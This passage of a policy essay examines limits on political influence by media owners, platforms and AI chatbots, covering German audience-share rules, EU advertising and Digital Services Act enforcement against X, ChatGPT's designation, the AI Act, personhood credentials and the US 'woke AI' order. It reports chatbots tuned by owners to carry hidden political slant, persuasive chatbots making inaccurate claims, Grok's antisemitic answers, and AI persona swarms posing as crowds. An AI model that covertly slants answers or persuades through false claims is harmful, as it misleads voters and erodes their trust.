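Politicians may also write limits to suit themselves. Incumbents are already well known, so a low limit can hurt challengers who need to advertise. In Britain, the Conservative government raised the party limit by 80% in 2023, when it expected to have more money than its opponents, but it lost the election the following year. Voters approved the Maine, Montana, Michigan, Arizona and Seattle measures, so this objection is weaker there. But Montana's Republican-controlled legislature can amend or repeal Initiative 194.

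Removing limits can favour one side just as much as imposing them. When the Supreme Court decided *NRSC v. FEC*, the three main Republican committees had $256 million in cash and the Democratic ones had about $126 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court strikes down curbs on coordinated campaign spending*. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the decision treats all parties equally. The rule does apply equally to all parties, but Rawls would also have asked how much it is worth to a party with half as much money as its rival.

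People who own media outlets would gain from almost any limit on spending, because newspapers and social networks become more valuable for reaching voters when rivals can't spend as much on advertising. Montana's exemption for news and commentary is justified, since without it the state could punish a newspaper for an editorial. But the exemption would still let a wealthy person use his company to buy a newspaper when it can't buy political advertisements, and Musk could still promote a candidate on X without counting the cost as a political contribution.

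## Limits on media ownership, reach and automated persuasion

Limits on political money do not cover what a platform's owner does with its feed. Other limits, most of them European, apply to the size of a company's audience, the sale of advertising, the design of feeds and the use of AI to persuade people.

Some of these limits require officials to judge content, and others don't. A regulator can count a channel's viewers without assessing its programmes, but to rule that a chatbot is biased, it has to decide what a fair answer would be, which gives it some power over public debate.

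### Share of the audience

Germany's states limit how much of the television audience one private company can hold. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 60 Sicherung der Meinungsvielfalt im Fernsehen* allows a company to run any number of national channels unless they give it "dominant power over opinion". The law presumes that a company has this power once its channels reach 30% of viewing, averaged over a year. The threshold drops to 25% if the company also dominates a related media market, or if all its media businesses together give it as much influence as a 30% television share would.

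For the 25% test, a company can subtract two percentage points if its most popular general channel carries regional programmes, and three more if it also gives airtime to independent broadcasters. The table applies both tests to four invented companies.

| Invented company | Television share | Share that counts | Presumed dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broadcaster with no other business | 31% | 31% | Yes |
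| A broadcaster that also dominates a related market | 27% | 27% | Yes, under the 25% test |
| The same company, with regional programmes and independent airtime | 27% | 27 − 2 − 3 = 22% | No |
| The owner of the most popular feed and chatbot | 0% | 0% | No |

An expert commission, the KEK, applies the tests, and the states' media regulators carry out its decisions. A company over the limit can't get new licences or buy more stations. It can sell some of its channels, shrink its related businesses or open its channels to other voices. If it does none of these, the regulators withdraw licences without compensation until it is no longer dominant.

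In the best-known case, in 2006, the KEK used an earlier version of the rule to stop the newspaper publisher Axel Springer from buying the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1. German courts later ruled the ban unlawful. ProSiebenSat.1 and its main private rival, RTL, now have a combined audience share of just over 35%, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), so a merger between them would trigger the presumption.

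The rule is preventive, and a company can exceed the limit simply because its channels are popular. MOM Deutschland's *Rechtliche Bestandsaufnahme* explains that Germany's Constitutional Court has repeatedly warned that harmful developments in the media are hard to reverse. The KEK does not have to show that the company slanted its news, which protects broadcasters from political judgements about their programmes. But the rule also does not restrict an owner with a 15% share who slants all of their coverage.

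The television rule does not cover X or ChatGPT because they have no television viewers. Even if social media and chatbots counted as related markets, this would matter only to a company with a large television audience. The KEK has warned since 2018 that people are moving to large platforms that select content with algorithms, and it concludes in its latest report that the television rule is no longer adequate.

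The states have agreed in principle to change the law, and in October 2025 they announced a comprehensive reform to cover companies with substantial influence over which content people can reach and find, according to the Rundfunkkommission's *Beschluss zu Eckpunkten DMStV* (2025). die medienanstalten's *Handlungsempfehlungen GVK Gutachten* (2026) recommends merger control across all media, as the European Media Freedom Act requires. One obstacle it identifies is that EU law generally leaves the regulation of a platform to the country where the platform is based, which is Ireland for X and ChatGPT.

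A wider rule would also need a way to compare an hour of television with an hour of talking to a chatbot. Suppose a company has 10% of television viewing and 60% of chatbot use. If the regulator decides that chatbots account for a tenth of all influence over opinion, the company's combined share is well below the limit:

(0.9 × 10%) + (0.1 × 60%) = 15%

If the regulator decides that chatbots account for half, the same company is over it:

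(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 60%) = 35%

Nobody knows the right weight. Persuasion experiments measure the effect of a conversation about politics, but most people use chatbots mainly for other things.

### Paid reach

The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied since October 10, 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and show who paid for them, how much, which vote or law they concern, and whether the advertiser targeted them at particular people. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only with their explicit consent, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnic origin or political opinions. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU generally may not buy political advertising. National authorities enforce the rules and can fine violators up to 6% of annual turnover.

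In response to the regulation, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025. Google argued that the definition of political advertising was so broad that it could not reliably identify every advertisement covered. Meta called the requirements unworkable and stopped accepting advertisements about social issues as well as elections. The regulation made a fairly small part of their business legally risky, though it did not require either company to stop selling these advertisements.

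Google and Meta's withdrawal from political advertising probably hurts newcomers most. A well-known politician with a million followers can still reach them without paying, while a new party or a local charity has lost one of the cheapest ways to find an audience. Feed algorithms also matter more, because a campaign can no longer pay either company to show people a message that its algorithms would not otherwise have shown them.

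An owner who promotes his own views may not need to buy advertising. The regulation also covers messages that a company produces in-house to influence a vote, so an authority might try to apply it to an owner who told engineers to boost one candidate. But it exempts personal opinions and, in most cases, editorial content, and the owner would claim both exemptions.

X also sells reach that looks less like advertising. It displays subscribers' replies to other people's posts more prominently, and more expensive subscriptions give a larger boost (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). A movement with a few thousand paying supporters could therefore make its views look more common than they are.

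### What X paid for

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and places the strictest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and fundamental rights. The European Commission enforces these duties and can impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

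In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. According to Fabbri, the Commission addressed the decision to Musk personally as well as to three companies, because he controlled them. None of the three breaches concerned the political slant of X's feed.

One of X's offences involved the blue checkmark. Twitter had used it to mark accounts whose owners' identities it had confirmed, but X sold it to subscribers after reviews that took an average of 53–79 seconds. X broke the Digital Services Act by suggesting that it had verified people when it hadn't. The Act does not require platforms to verify users, according to the Polish regulator UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025).

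Another breach concerned X's public archive of advertisements. Users could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time, so they couldn't find a campaign they hadn't already heard of. The software made them wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds for each report, even an empty one. The archive contained only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of French users.

X had also obstructed researchers. The Act entitles them to publicly available data for studying systemic risks, but X had rejected 95.8% of applications as of May 2024. This breach matters most for detecting a tuned feed, because few research teams could afford to repeat the experiment that Gauthier and colleagues ran without X's help. With free access to X's data, researchers could at least check which accounts and topics the algorithm promoted, though they would still need an experiment to measure the effect on opinions.

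Musk portrays the case as censorship. CryptoSlate's *Elon Musk claims European Commission offered X ‘secret illegal deal’* reports that in July 2024 he claimed the Commission had offered X an "illegal secret deal" to avoid a fine by quietly censoring speech. Calvet-Bademunt, whose organisation campaigns for free speech, replied that the supposed deal was neither illegal nor very secret. He added that the Commission's early findings did not cover "information manipulation", which it was still investigating.

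The Commission made the accusation of censorship harder to answer by not publishing its decision about transparency. The Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released the text in January 2026. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, reports that the Commission refused his organisation's request for it partly to protect companies' commercial interests.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve the archive and researchers' access. X promised to give eligible researchers free access to data and to stop prohibiting them from collecting public posts automatically. An outside auditor will check the changes. The board of national regulators had called the original plan "overall inadequate" (Pala, 2026, *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*), and the Commission then clarified several points. X has also relabelled its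 "verified" accounts "Premium" (Hancock, 2026, *EU akzeptiert Plan von Musks X zur Einhaltung digitaler Vorschriften*).

### Regulating the feed itself

A separate European Commission investigation, opened in December 2023, bears more directly on an owner's influence. It examines whether X dealt properly with the risks of its feed algorithm. The investigation was extended in January 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The extension covers X's switch to a Grok-based feed, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*.

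In November 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's "For You" feed draws people into streams of videos about subjects such as sadness and body image, which can harm their mental health. The Commission thinks TikTok may have to stop using viewing time to choose videos and rely more on what users say they want (Society for Computers & Law, *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*). TikTok called the findings fundamentally inaccurate and said it gives users direct control over what they see (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*).

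The Commission's reasons concern well-being, but a similar change could also affect political content. If X's algorithm favoured conservative posts only because they held people's attention, as Quattrociocchi suggested, giving less weight to attention might remove much of the slant without requiring officials to decide how many conservative posts are acceptable. This would not work if an owner had deliberately boosted his own side.

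It would be much more dangerous for the Commission to decide what political balance a feed should have. The Act leaves some room for this, because "negative effects on electoral processes" could mean either fake accounts that spread the wrong polling date or a large number of posts by a party that officials dislike. Rules on data access and user choice avoid this problem.

Letting users choose their feed has limits too. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling their users. X's chronological feed appears to meet this requirement, but switching to it had no detectable effect on opinions in the feed experiment. That experiment took place in the United States, where the Act does not apply.

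### Chatbots as search engines

On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot in the Digital Services Act's strictest category. The European Commission classified it as a very large search engine because it can search the web, and about 159 million people in the EU use that function each month. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess the service's risks, including those to elections, under the rules described in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must also pay for annual outside audits and give approved researchers access to data.

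It is less clear whether these duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI also has to assess. This matters because ChatGPT may answer a question such as whether immigration lowers wages entirely from its training.

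The Act lists harm to media pluralism as a risk. AlgorithmWatch is already using researchers' access rights to examine whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could use the same rights to study whether ChatGPT cites some newspapers more than others, or relies heavily on a source such as Grokipedia.

How the EU's Digital Services Act applies to Grok depends on Grok's connection to X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed its risks. None of X's three annual risk reports did so. The Commission asked X about Grok's antisemitic posts in September 2025, according to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*, but the formal investigation it opened in January 2026 is mainly about sexualised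 images of real people, including children. That investigation was still open when Vergnolle wrote in early December.

Vergnolle reasonably asks what the Act can achieve against more contested harms if the Commission can't act effectively against plainly illegal images. A decision against X could still make it harder for companies to leave a chatbot out of their risk reports, and a future report on Grok would have to consider elections.

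### Automated persuasion

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. National authorities enforce the ban, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

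Ordinary political argument falls outside it. A chatbot that argues for a higher minimum wage with accurate statistics isn't manipulating people, even though it may change many minds. The most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments are harder to classify because they made many inaccurate claims. An authority would have to show that the operator's techniques were deceptive and that a changed vote counts as significant harm. No prominent case has yet tested either point.

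The Act also classifies AI systems intended to influence how people vote as "high-risk", so their providers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Tools that only help organise a campaign, such as by planning a canvasser's route, are exempt. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

A general chatbot tuned by its owner would probably escape this category because its stated purpose is to answer questions. The owner could say any political effect was accidental, and an instruction such as "assume that the media are biased" doesn't mention voting. A campaign that built a chatbot to win votes would find it much harder to deny that purpose, so the rule may affect small campaigns more than the companies whose models they use.

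Labelling rules have applied since August 2026, although the deadline for adding machine-readable marks to AI output was later for older systems. People must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Labels help against impersonation but may do little against persuasion. Lin's chatbots changed participants' opinions even though the participants knew they were talking to an AI.

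AI developers also limit political uses of their models. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its models for political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban but narrowed it in September 2025 to uses that are deceptive, disrupt elections or target particular voters. OpenAI has sometimes enforced its rules against well-funded customers. In January 2024 it suspended the account of Delphi, which had built a chatbot imitating presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a super PAC that supported him.

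Like developers' rules on seizures of power, these policies depend on the developer's willingness to enforce them. They bind customers but not the company's owner, who can change the policy or the model. A developer could also enforce them strictly against one party and leniently against another, and outsiders would know only about the suspensions that became public. The policies do not affect a campaign that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

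### Proving that an account is a person

Swarms of AI personas make a few operators look like a crowd. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence in which an organisation, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and gives them at most one digital credential. When they join a website, the credential proves that its holder is a person without revealing a name. This defence does not involve judging what anyone writes.

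The credential produces a different pseudonym for each website. A forum can therefore tell whether a credential has already opened an account there, but it can't connect that account with the person's account on a dating site. The issuer can't see where people use their credentials. This should hold even if the issuer and the websites share their records, because cryptography lets the holder prove that a credential is valid without showing which one it is.

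Credentials would limit fake numbers without eliminating them. Suppose a forum accepts credentials from five issuers and allows one account for each credential. One person could have up to five accounts, so an operator who wanted 1,000 personas would need at least 200 people:

1,000 ÷ 5 = 200

Finding 200 people willing to lend or sell their credentials is possible, but it costs money and one of them might reveal the scheme. Requiring credentials would therefore restore, on a small scale, the need for human accomplices that AI otherwise removes. But a credential doesn't prove that a person wrote a message, since its holder could let an AI do all the posting.

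The main objection concerns privacy and control. The cryptography can hide a person's activity, but issuers still have to check identities, and some would hold documents or biometric data that could leak. A government that issued the only accepted credential could deny it to a dissident or a refugee, who would then lose access to much of public debate. Websites might also start to require a credential where anonymity had caused no problem. Adler and colleagues recommend several competing issuers to reduce these risks, although this would allow each person more accounts.

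A private issuer can also become powerful. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, verifies people by scanning their irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting this data after complaints about consent and the enrolment of minors. The company behind the project said its methods were lawful and protected privacy. Even with good safeguards, a firm that decides who counts as a person online would need outside oversight.

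Credentials would not have changed X's feed or Grok's answers, because Musk doesn't need fake people to influence either.

### Publishing instructions and testing for slant

Publishing the system prompt and running independent tests are the measures most likely to reveal an owner's influence. Publication exposed the changes to Grok's instructions in 2025, but it is mostly voluntary. A company can also publish one prompt while using another, so an inspector would have to compare the published text with the instructions in use. A dated record of every change would also let outsiders see whether a new instruction appeared just before an election.

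Someone also has to test a model's answers, because prompts don't reveal what it learned in training. One method is to make opposing requests in matching words, such as for one essay supporting stricter gun laws and another opposing them. The tester then checks whether both essays are equally long, well argued and free of disclaimers. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025 and used it to compare its own models with competitors'. An outsider would need to repeat such tests, because a company that chooses the questions and the grader can influence the result without meaning to.

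The test also has to cover the version the public uses. An audit of the version of Grok sold to businesses would have missed most of the slant that the New York Times found. Auditors could ask the same questions every week and report any sudden changes in the answers, which would draw attention to an owner's interventions even if nobody agreed on which answers were neutral.

The DSA already requires annual audits of the largest services, but these check compliance with the Act and do not have to measure political slant. Requiring political balance in the United States would be very difficult. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to display are protected speech, and that a state may not override them to create what it considers a better balance. A rule that required only disclosure would be more likely to survive in court,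 though companies could still challenge it as compelled speech.

### The order on "woke AI"

The US government has tried to influence the politics of AI models through its purchasing. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

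The order's stated purpose is accuracy. Its best-known example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, because its developer had prioritised diversity. Google apologised for such errors in 2024. The order acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. Developers can comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results, without revealing its weights.

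There is a good case for a rule of this kind. If an official asks an AI to summarise public comments on a new law, a hidden slant in the summary would be as harmful as one in a chatbot for voters. The condition about easily visible judgements is also sensible because it targets concealed bias.

The order treats ideologies unequally. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and lists concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of it. Researchers disagree about how much those concepts explain, but a model can discuss the evidence for them without being partisan. The same objection would apply to an order that named only conservative ideas as dogma.

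Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, argued that the order pressures companies to adopt the administration's views. Most developers don't want the expense of training a separate model for the government. If they adjust their main model to keep federal contracts, the public will get the adjusted answers too. The pressure works even if no agency cancels a contract, because companies can't be sure which answers officials will consider woke.

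The later guidance was milder than critics had feared. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to add the two principles to their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures. Developers mainly have to supply documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report bad answers. The guidance doesn't require a model to reach any particular score. In March 2026 the government's central purchasing agency proposed a standard contract clause that included the principles.

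Grok's case was an early indication of how the order might work. In August 2025 a coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen argued that Grok's antisemitic and conspiratorial answers disqualified it under the order's own principles. The purchasing agency still agreed in September to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each. By then xAI had apologised for the antisemitic posts and changed Grok's instructions. The deal doesn't prove favouritism, since the agency made similarly cheap deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But without a public test, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were applying the same standard to every company.

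The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department shows what officials can do to a supplier they are angry with, although it was not about political slant. A vague neutrality clause would give officials another reason to end a contract, and a later president of either party could redefine neutrality without asking Congress.

### Which limits leave content alone

A limit is harder to abuse if its enforcers don't need to know which side a speaker is on. The table compares the measures by this standard and by whether they would affect an owner who tunes a feed or chatbot.

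| Measure | What must someone judge? | Does the speaker's viewpoint matter? | Does it affect such an owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German audience limit | How many people watch | No | Only with a large television audience |
| EU advertising rules | Whether a message is political and who paid | No, but its subject does | Rarely |
| DSA rules on data access | Whether researchers can get the data | No | Indirectly, by making slant easier to find |
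| DSA duty to reduce election risks | Whether a service harms elections | It could | Possibly |
| AI Act ban on manipulation | Whether a technique deceives people and causes serious harm | It shouldn't | Only in extreme cases |
| Personhood credentials | Whether an account belongs to a separate person | No | No |
| Publication of system prompts | Whether the published version is complete | No | Yes, if the slant comes from the prompt |
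| US procurement order | Whether a model is neutral | Yes | Only if the owner wants federal contracts |

Most of the measures that ignore viewpoint were not designed for owners and barely affect them. The exceptions are openness measures, such as data access and published prompts. Under these, Musk can still make Grok as conservative as he likes, but users, journalists and competitors can find out if he does. The effect of these measures then depends on whether users care enough to leave, which is easier with a chatbot than with a social network where all their contacts are.

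The American order includes a rule of this kind, which allows partisan judgements that users can easily see. The order would still protect officials from hidden bias if it dropped its list of disapproved ideas and required every supplier to publish its instructions and take the same independent test. These changes would also give a president much less power to decide what counts as bias.
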